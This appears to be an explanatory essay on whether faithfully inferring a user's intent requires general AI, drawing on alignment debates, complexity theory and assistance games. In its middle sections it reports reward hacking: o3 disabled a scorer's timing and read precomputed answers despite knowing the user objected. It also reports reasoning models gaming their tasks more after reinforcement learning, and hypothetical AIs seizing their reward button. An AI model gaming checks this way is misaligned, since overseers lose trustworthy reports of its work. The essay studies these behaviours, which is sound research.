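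Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how much of this work they take over from the user. (Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote reference articles on AI alignment.) At the lowest level, a system asked to cure cancer may propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and the user has to veto it. At the next level, the system takes into account that people care about health, so its plan includes sealing any blood vessels it cuts. More advanced systems keep track of what the user expects to happen and point out where their own predictions differ. Faithful intent inference has to reach at least that level, because people would insist on some limits that they haven't thought about.

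### Relying on precedent

An assistant that keeps to conventional means might avoid bad consequences without foreseeing them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses the example of making a burrito. If a system learns the simplest rule that separates five burritos from five other objects, that rule might allow a burrito containing botulinum toxin. An extra example could teach the system to avoid botulinum, but it might still use ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative system looks instead for a simple rule that allows as little as possible. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so the hope is that such a rule would exclude even poisons nobody thought to mention.

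The same idea applies to plans. A conservative system asked for a burrito would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build microscopic machines to assemble it. If it had to do something unusual, it would flag that step for the user to check. A firefighter who carries someone down the stairs doesn't have to work out how an explosion would throw a body, because they never consider using one.

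In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky describes another option, a system that tries not to affect anything unnecessarily and tells the user about any large effects it expects. It doesn't have to predict which effects people would call harmful, and he thought it would probably be much easier to build than a system that understood all of human value. Christiano doubted that a system could carry out instructions without good predictions about the user, since avoiding harm means predicting what the user would consider harmful. But he thought rough predictions would prevent most disasters. For example, a system doesn't need a subtle theory of human values to predict that people won't give instructions they know will kill them. Elsewhere on Arbital, he suggested treating an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps the user would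 approve of, and letting the system learn from people to avoid large side effects.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much a system must know about people. Both proposals still require knowledge of the world, because a system must foresee a large side effect before it can avoid or report it.

The assistant could also stop when it is unsure. Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* suggests telling a system to check with people before doing anything consequential and to review the predicted consequences in several ways. Again, the system has to recognise which steps are consequential. It also can't stop every time a plan involves an unfamiliar subject, because it is an error to call a request unclear when the available evidence would settle what it means.

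*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a suitably cautious agent can avoid new kinds of disaster even if its designers can't define them. The idealised agent weights many models of the world by how well they fit its experience. It keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover, for example, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose. For a broad range of possible events, designers can make the agent cautious enough that it will almost certainly not be the first to cause one. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help.

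Running this agent exactly would take an impractical amount of computation. The proof also assumes that one of the world models the agent considers is correct. Cohen and Hutter removed the need to define bad outcomes, but their agent therefore needs a very broad set of hypotheses about how the world works.

### When there is no precedent

New and powerful methods weaken all of these replies, because nobody has experience of their effects. A type of drug invented last week has no track record, unlike making burritos, which people have done millions of times. People also turn to a capable assistant because conventional methods have failed, and an assistant limited to familiar methods could do little more to cure a cancer than doctors already do. A wide margin doesn't solve this, since nobody knows how wide it should be for an untried method.

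*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for departing too far from a base model that imitates people. The paper analyses an ideal imitator that has observed trusted people. In a new situation, it can't predict with certainty what those people would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take, especially actions that are simple to describe. A reward-seeking agent can then take one of these actions and incur only a small penalty, however safely the people behaved.

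More data helps very little because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also trained an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it more for more positive replies from a simulated student. Empty replies counted as neutral, and with a large enough penalty budget the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. Another language model chose the trained agent's conversations over the original Mixtral's only 11 percent of the time.

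A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the proof concerns agents that pursue a flawed reward, which an assistant need not do. But it matters for intent inference that a record of what people have approved is weak evidence of what they would approve in very different circumstances.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently, and the approach would limit what a very capable system could achieve. The people the imitator asks may not know what a new method will do either. Step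 3 of the argument is therefore much stronger for new methods than for familiar ones.

### "Do the right thing"

If a system could follow any instruction, it could presumably follow "do the right thing", so solving instruction following would also solve ethics. Yudkowsky similarly concludes in his essay that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the user's standards of judgement, to which the user can simply say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."

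In everyday use, "do the right thing" is usually easy to interpret. A manager who says it about an overcharged customer means "give them a refund". A speaker may instead mean "do whatever is actually right, even if I would have chosen something else", and that intent is also easy to infer. Finding out what is right is part of execution, like working out the physicist's integral. An assistant that admitted it didn't know what was right could still have inferred the intent faithfully.

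Ethics adds a complication, because the right action may be one the speaker would not accept. Suppose a factory owner says "do the right thing about the pollution", and the right thing is to close the factory. If the owner would immediately reject closing it, their intent doesn't settle what to do, and the assistant should point out the conflict. Closing the factory anyway would require ethical judgement beyond intent inference, and it would not be what the owner meant.

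LessWrong's *FAI-complete* defines a separate term, "Friendly AI-complete", for any problem whose solution would in effect be a Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that is safe and good for people. The article cites Yudkowsky's argument that a question-answering machine would meet this standard if it could correctly answer "What should I do?" But this is a standard for values. A machine might be able to carry out almost any task and still answer that question badly, so the term does not help to show that inferring intent takes general capability.

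### From foresight to capability

Step 5 of the argument from consequences claims that only a generally capable system can have foresight in every field. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result in the opposite direction. They considered an agent in a finite environment that it can fully observe. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If P is the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, then someone who knows only how the agent would act can estimate P with an error of at most

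√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. If a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices reveal the underlying probabilities. The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

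So an agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have learned to predict its environment. Step 5 depends on the converse, that a system able to predict well in every field can also act well in all of them. Richens and colleagues say that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, without further experience. But the system still has to find that policy. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly how any move will change the board, but will still lose to a good player. An assistant that infers intent has to recognise when a proposed plan would have consequences the person would reject, which is often much easier than finding a plan that works. A safety inspector may see that an engine design would be dangerous without being able to design a better one.

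The predictions don't have to be complete either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An assistant doesn't need to know how a disk stores data to foresee that deleting the client's footage would lose it for good. Some judgements require expertise, and deciding whether a new drug would damage the liver might take nearly as much pharmacology as inventing it. But if the available evidence can't settle the question, the assistant is right to say so.

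The arguments therefore support a weaker version of the prerequisite claim. To infer intent reliably for open-ended tasks, an assistant that takes actions needs broad predictive knowledge, especially when it uses unfamiliar methods. It does not need full general capability, because it can recognise an unacceptable plan without being able to produce a good one. For some tasks, the gap between the two may be small in practice, since developers could combine a good predictor with a program that proposes plans and keep the plans predicted to work. This might be enough to organise a conference, where workable plans are easy to think of, but would help much less with a difficult proof.

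## Whether a capable system will understand instructions and act on them

A system can foresee the consequences of a plan without being able to do everything, but one that can do almost everything should be able to work out what people mean. This is true almost by definition, because interpreting a request is a cognitive task and general capability covers most cognitive tasks. There could still be exceptions, just as some people have high general ability but struggle with irony. Even a very capable assistant has to ask when the evidence doesn't settle what someone means.

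Whether the assistant would then do what she means is a separate question, which people who write about AI risk have argued over since at least 2012.

### Too confused to be dangerous

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, replied that such a machine is a contradiction. At its strongest, his argument runs as follows:

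1. A machine that nobody can stop must understand the world extremely well, including people.
2. It would therefore know that the people who told it to maximise human pleasure did not mean a dopamine drip.
3. It would also know that its own reasoning and programming can contain mistakes.
4. So if its planning led to the drip, it would recognise the plan as a mistake and not carry it out.

A machine too confused for step 2 would also be confused about many other things, such as how much current its own circuits can take, and would never become powerful. Bill Hibbard had made a similar point in 2006 about an imaginary AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because its programmers taught it to recognise happiness from smiles. He pointed out that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

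To support step 3, Loosemore lists the limitations the machine would know it has. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. Its engineers could point this out and tell it that the drip plan is the kind of error to expect. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and thinks no intelligent system could act on it while knowing how fallible it is. In a later online discussion, he imagined a gardening AI whose planner is certain that it should pick strawberries with a flamethrower, even though people in the kitchen protest and everything else the AI knows about strawberries counts against the plan.

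Loosemore also suggested adding code that checks the machine's goals against what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this idea and objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore answered that a machine required to ask before acting would also have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain.

### Knowing without caring

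Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Loosemore in 2013. He argued that understanding an instruction does not give a system a motive to follow it, and that nobody can tell a system to understand them before it understands anything.

Bensinger accepted that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did, but its goals would determine what it did with that knowledge. Suppose developers trained the office assistant only to free as many gigabytes as possible. It would still have reason to delete the client's footage, because that would free more gigabytes, even if it knew that the lead wanted to keep the footage and that its developers would regret having trained it this way. MIRI's researchers compared this to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction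 and still use contraception.

Step 4 is therefore the weakness in Loosemore's argument, because a plan is a mistake only by some standard. A competent gardener would drop the strawberry plan because delivering charcoal to the kitchen fails by the gardener's own standard. The drip plan fails by the standard the programmers had in mind, but it may succeed by the one they wrote. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* illustrated this by giving the machine a more exact goal, to keep human brain chemistry as close as possible to a state extracted from training data. That machine could fully accept that its beliefs might be wrong, but evidence about what its programmers wanted has no bearing on whether brain chemistry matches the data. The scenario requires a machine that doesn't treat its goal as something that could be wrong, and such a machine can still know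 that its logic is fallible.

Loosemore replied that checking with people is part of the goal, so the machine would pursue it as strongly as anything else. That would work, but it assumes that the programmers have already managed to give the machine this goal. His critics also had a different kind of machine in mind, one that keeps its goals separate from its knowledge. Loosemore associated that design with logic-based AI, which had produced no system with human-level general ability. He preferred designs closer to the brain, in which many weak constraints jointly determine both what the system believes and what it does. In such a system, all its knowledge about pleasure would directly influence its plans.

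Philosophers have a related dispute about the "orthogonality thesis", Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve a given goal, while the prediction of superintelligent AI concerns general intelligence. A generally intelligent system could presumably question its goals, but it would need a standard to judge them by, and that standard might not match what its users meant.

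*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis more directly. It argues that intelligence and values cannot be fully separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore considers it highly unrealistic that an AI told to make paperclips would turn the whole Earth into them. The argument is a reason to think that an intelligent system must value something, but not that it will value what the person instructing it wants, since an animal's learning serves the animal's own needs.

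### Telling a system to understand

Bensinger also argues that programmers can't use a finished system's intelligence to design its first version. They can't just tell an early system, "when you are clever enough to understand what we mean, do that," because they have to express this in code before the system can interpret it, using whatever signs of good behaviour they can think of. If they choose the wrong signs, the mature system will pursue those, even if it understands the error.

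He also thought developers would probably build powerful AI before solving this problem, partly because intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while doing what people want helps with hardly any. This comparison leaves out a commercial reason to work on the problem, since customers want assistants that do what they ask.

Bensinger then considered whether programmers could solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the system follows the real meaning of any instruction, and then just tell it to "satisfy my preferences". He doubted that this would save any work, because a general theory of meaning may already contain a general theory of preference. A system might need a detailed understanding of human beliefs and values before it could know what "be friendly" requires in every situation.

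Bensinger raised the possibility that a solver for meaning could also be used to solve preference, by asking it what "my preferences" refers to in each case. Preference would then reduce to meaning, so meaning would be at least as hard as preference. He gave no procedure for this reduction. He also suggested that meaning may be ten thousand different problems with no single solver, which would undermine it.

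The proposed reduction has the same gap as the argument about "do the right thing", since a listener can understand "satisfy my preferences" without knowing what those preferences are. Inferring intent takes some knowledge of them, but much less than a general theory. Language models also give a practical reason to doubt that programmers need a general theory of meaning or preference, because the models learned a good deal about both from text without their developers writing down either theory.

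### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. His argument was about specifying human values in a form people can use, which he thought MIRI had portrayed as hard. People could now ask a model whether an outcome was good, he said, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. The model also generally did what users intended, even when their words literally meant something else. He distinguished specification from understanding human values, which he agreed MIRI had never considered the obstacle, and from getting an AI to pursue them, which he didn't think GPT-4 had solved.

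Barnett cited a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares to show what MIRI had expected. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such tasks.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, useful in principle but no help with the main obstacle. Soares said the hard part of specification had always been finding a description of good outcomes that stays accurate when a very powerful system optimises for it, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He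 thought ordinary people couldn't directly supply such a description either. Bensinger denied that MIRI's pessimism had ever depended on computers being bad at language.

Another reply was that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, but that this would not make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

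Much of the argument was about what MIRI had said years earlier. On the substance, Barnett's evidence was good for ordinary requests, since GPT-4 usually identified what people wanted. But Soares was asking for a specification that holds up under much stronger optimisation, and sensible answers to everyday questions can't show whether a model provides one.

Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general scientific ability. This is evidence against the timing claim, which looks wrong for everyday instructions unless GPT-4 itself counts as general AI. The claim remains untested for open-ended tasks at high reliability, because GPT-4 had not reached that standard. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder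 than understanding a sentence in English". That prediction could still turn out to be right, because the commenter allowed up to a few decades between understanding English and controlling the Earth.

### What later models add

Later models show more clearly that a system can understand what a user wants without doing it. In one test in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already computed and stopped the system from timing it properly. When METR, which evaluates AI models, asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it maintained that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so not every case involved knowingly ignoring the user's intention. The model may also have treated the tests as puzzles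 in which tricks are fair, although on another task instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily close the gap between understanding instructions and acting on them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The trained models exploited flaws in their tasks between 32 and 170 percent more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

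These results count against step 4 of Loosemore's argument. The models are neural networks, which resemble the designs he favoured more than the logical ones he criticised, yet o3 carried out a plan that it could identify as unwanted. He could answer that training a model to get high scores brings back the single dominant goal he wanted designers to avoid. But the results also don't fit the old picture of a machine that follows instructions too literally, because o3 could tell what the user meant.

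### Using a system's understanding to set its goal

Seth Herd takes a middle position in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. He discusses a debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed the idea that an AI asked to fix climate change might do so by eliminating humans. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they had made the request. Herd agrees with Bensinger that understanding the request would not make the machine want to fulfil it, but he thinks developers can use a system's understanding to define its goals.

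Earlier writers had mostly ruled out setting an AI's goals after it had learned much, because they feared that it might improve suddenly and unpredictably. Herd points out that neural networks gain ability fairly predictably during training, at least below human level. Developers could pause training when a system has a usable concept of human flourishing but is not yet dangerous, and make that concept its goal. If this works, it answers Bensinger's point about the order of events, because the system would already understand the concept when developers set the goal.

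Developers already do something like this when they train a model on human ratings of its answers. A limited number of ratings is enough to shape its behaviour broadly because the model has already learned the relevant concepts. Herd doesn't consider this method promising on its own, however. For an agent built on a language model, developers can also state the goals in plain English. Steve Byrnes has proposed a more direct method for AI that resembles the brain. Developers would pause the system, get it to represent human flourishing, see which of its internal units were active, and adjust the part that evaluates plans so that it favours those units.

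*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives some small-scale evidence that a connection of this kind can work. It examined messages whose senders wanted either recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier using the internal state of a small model, Qwen-3B, identified which one the sender wanted without error. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model gave unrequested feedback about 35 percent of the time. Shifting its internal state in a direction closely tied to the intent improved its replies as much as an explicit instruction did. The model therefore had information about the intent that it wasn't fully using, and the researchers could make it act on that information. However, the study tested only one simple kind of intent, and some other models already replied as the sender wanted.

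A more capable system might interfere with the connection. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can attach a description of human values to an AI directly, because the description has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button. The AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button satisfies its goal just as well. Barnett is more optimistic that people can keep control of the mechanism, partly because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. Herd's own reservations are that the goal would match human values only loosely and might not survive further learning, self-modification or unfamiliar circumstances.

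A loose match may be enough for a system that only has to follow instructions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that such a system's most important motivation is to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that this leaves much more room for error than giving an AI long-term goals of its own.

### Which parts concern inference

Loosemore and his MIRI critics largely agree that a dangerous machine would know what people meant, which is a claim about inference. Bensinger's suggestion that meaning contains preference is also about inference. Whether a machine would abandon a plan that it knew people would reject is a question about motivation. So is whether Herd's methods would work, although they rely on the system having first inferred something correctly. The dispute over GPT-4 involved both inference and motivation. Barnett argued that a model can report what people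 want, which is inference, while Yudkowsky asked what would make a system act on the report. Soares demands a description that survives powerful optimisation, which requires the inference to be more reliable.

Only the inference matters for whether faithful intent inference is AI-complete.

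## How hard intent inference is to compute, and what asking changes

Even an assistant with the right motives has to infer what the team lead wants done from her one sentence. Once that problem is stated mathematically, complexity theorists can study how quickly the required computation grows with the number of possible goals. A common formulation treats intent inference as planning in reverse.

### Planning in reverse

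Allen's railway clerk already worked this way, with rough ratings for the plans it considered. Later models use probabilities instead. An observer who knows how people plan can estimate how likely a person with a given goal would be to act in a given way. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each goal, given the action. If θ is an intent and u is what the person said, the rule is

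P(θ | u) = P(u | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) P(θ′),

where the sum covers every intent θ′ that the listener considers. P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the intent before the person spoke. P(u | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that intent would choose those words.

Suppose the assistant considers three things the lead might want when she types "free up space on the team's server before Monday".

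| What she may want | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old build outputs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Move old files to an archive and delete nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Add a disk and leave the files alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each by 0.41 gives the posterior, the probability of each intent after hearing her words. (The posteriors add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Her words changed the probabilities very little. Deletion is still the most likely intent, but an assistant that acted on it would be wrong about half the time.

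Other evidence can help more. Suppose the assistant finds an email in which the lead asks a supplier for disk prices. If she would send such an email with probability 0.6 when she wants a disk and 0.05 otherwise, applying the rule again raises the probability that she wants one from 15 to 67 percent.

The rule can't produce an intent that the assistant hasn't considered. Perhaps the lead wants space freed only after a lawyer has looked at the disk. If that possibility isn't on the assistant's list, its prior is effectively zero, and no evidence can raise its probability.

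### How the search grows

*Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) used a larger version of this model to study how hard communication is to compute. Some neuroscientists had argued that communication is easy because the brain extracts intentions directly from other people's actions, while some theorists had argued that it is intractable in principle because a person could have indefinitely many intentions. For example, someone giving a thumbs-up that clearly means "OK" might be accepting a deal or an invitation to dinner.

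In the model, a sender has communicative goals, which the receiver is supposed to recognise, and background goals, which the sender pursues at the same time. A driver who signals to a second driver that the second driver's lights are off is also trying to drive safely and stay on route. The receiver observes a series of actions and events and must find the most probable combination of communicative goals. The sender must find actions that achieve the background goals and lead the receiver to the right interpretation.

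Van Rooij and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It is therefore very unlikely that any efficient method can solve every case of either.

Background goals cause much of the receiver's difficulty. To work out how probable an interpretation is, the receiver has to consider it alongside every combination of background goals, since any goal might explain part of what the sender did. Ten yes-or-no goals have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have 1,048,576. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would take about a second for 20 goals, nearly 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60.

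The researchers then asked which quantities must stay small for the receiver's problem to be tractable, meaning that the running time grows only polynomially with everything else.

| What stays small | Receiver's problem |
|---|---|
| Number of background goals and number of communicative goals | Tractable |
| Number of background goals and ambiguity of the signal | Tractable |
| Ambiguity of the signal only | Intractable |
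| Number of communicative goals only | Intractable |

A signal has low ambiguity if its most probable interpretation has a probability close to 1. Low ambiguity alone doesn't make intent inference easy to compute, because the receiver can establish how probable the best interpretation is only by doing the calculation, which still covers every combination of background goals.

The sender's problem needs tighter limits to become tractable. It is tractable if there are few goals of both kinds and the sender needs only a short series of actions, because the sender can then simulate how the receiver would interpret each possible series. Settling for approximate answers may not help, because many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate. Van Rooij and colleagues conjectured that their results would still hold if small errors were allowed.

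The model leaves out much of what makes a task open-ended. In it, both parties already know everything relevant, including which goals and actions matter and how they affect one another, and the receiver can observe every relevant action and event. In the server example, the assistant would already know about the audit, the client's contract and the only copy of the footage. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledged that finding out what is relevant might itself take a great deal of computation. So the proof doesn't measure the difficulty Fodor described, that anything a listener knows might turn out to matter.

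### Why NP-hard does not mean AI-complete

The two terms are easy to confuse because both rely on reductions. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that logic problems can be converted into receiver's problems. To show that the receiver's problem is AI-complete, someone would have to convert every problem that people can solve into it, including diagnosing a patient or writing a novel. A fast, exact solver for the receiver's problem would be astonishing, and it could also produce optimal timetables. But someone would still have to supply all the goals and probabilities, and the solver would contain no information about servers.

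NP-hardness also concerns worst cases. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete, but it is easy if each clause has only two terms. People usually understand one another quickly and with few errors, so either everyday conversation consists mostly of easy cases, or people aren't solving the problem as the model defines it. Van Rooij and colleagues accepted this and concluded that their unrestricted model covers situations in which efficient communication is impossible. In ordinary conversation, a listener can often assume that the speaker has few background goals that would change the meaning of a request.

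The hardest cases don't support the prerequisite claim either. If a request's meaning depended on 60 interacting background goals, a human colleague would probably misunderstand it too. Solving such cases therefore requires something other than general intelligence, at least of the human kind. These cases also matter little for faithful intent inference unless they are common among the instructions assistants receive.

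Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, interprets Fodor's argument as a claim about complexity. On this reading, human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem" of working out what is relevant, and that problem is intractable in general. Since nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, Guerzhoy concludes only that human-level language *may* be intractable for machines.

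### Whether a machine could learn it from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by having a machine learn from data. This would presumably rule out learning to infer intent as people do. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behaved in different situations. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

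The proof is meant to show that a method for doing this would also solve a problem that theorists consider intractable. In that problem, either a short program predicts some data perfectly or no short program predicts it appreciably better than chance, and the task is to tell which.

Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* identifies a gap in the proof, which needs a method that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, follow the rules. Ingenia's method could exploit this structure and still fail on arbitrary data. The proof therefore shows only that a machine can't efficiently learn every pattern a short program could produce, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

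Guerzhoy objects that the argument would also make tasks that computers can already do intractable. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The argument would also apply to the simple task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is below a certain level.

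This rebuttal doesn't show that a machine can learn human behaviour efficiently, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He offers a separate argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient solution. However, evolution took billions of years and a whole planet, so what was feasible for evolution could still be out of reach for engineers.

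### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Unlimited computing power would make NP-hardness irrelevant, but it would not solve the next problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. The observer wants to explain this behaviour, or policy, π. The explanation has two parts: a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The two parts must satisfy

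p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for *any* reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose the team lead clears out old builds every month. She may want free disk space and be good at getting it, want a full disk and be perfectly wrong about how to get one, or have no preference and clear out the builds by reflex. All three explanations fit everything she has done and will do.

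Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any reasonable programming language, the reflex explanation is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little to a program, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

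They argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People still often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. An assistant needs these assumptions too, but it can't learn them from observation alone.

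Listening to what people say doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is behaviour too. Someone who always said the opposite of what she wanted would say "delete them" when she wanted to keep the builds. Language models can learn from many written explanations of why people act as they do, and may pick up the shared assumptions from them. But developers who rely on this are assuming that those explanations are roughly right. The theorem therefore suggests that inferring intent requires assumptions about people that reasoning ability alone doesn't provide.

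### How much the parties have to communicate

People can state their goals as well as reveal them through what they do, but communication has a minimum cost. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. An objective gives every possible state of a task a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective differ by no more than a tolerance ε. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method requires at least on the order of

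M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The formula omits a constant, so it is useful only for comparisons. Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the bound by 100, and going from two agents to six multiplies it by nine. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

For a broad class of methods in which each message changes beliefs gradually, the bound also grows with the number of possible states multiplied by how far apart the agents' beliefs start. Agents with limited computing power may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states if their beliefs differ only about an extremely rare state.

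Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek agreement on a short list. But the general bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it is prohibitive only if that number is enormous. An instruction from one person to one assistant usually involves few objectives, and the two may start with similar beliefs about the task. These bounds are therefore a more serious obstacle to inferring everyone's reflective preferences than to inferring what the lead wants done with a disk. They also describe worst cases, as NP-hardness does.

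### Games in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model in which the machine takes part in the communication. A human and a robot play a game with a shared reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates them during the game. The rules don't mention teaching or learning, but both players benefit when the robot finds out the goal. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

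In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would conclude that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects her to teach it can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

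A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can get stuck. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, which can be called A and B. At one point, A requires a block at the side, while B allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person is ignoring it, seeing a block at the side raises its probability for A from b to at most

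2b / (1 + b).

A robot that starts at 0.2 therefore reaches only 0.33 and goes on to build B, and the person can do nothing on that turn to prevent it. A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves would identify A immediately, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top. Participants in Bohn and Frank's experiments reasoned similarly about which toy a cartoon animal wanted.

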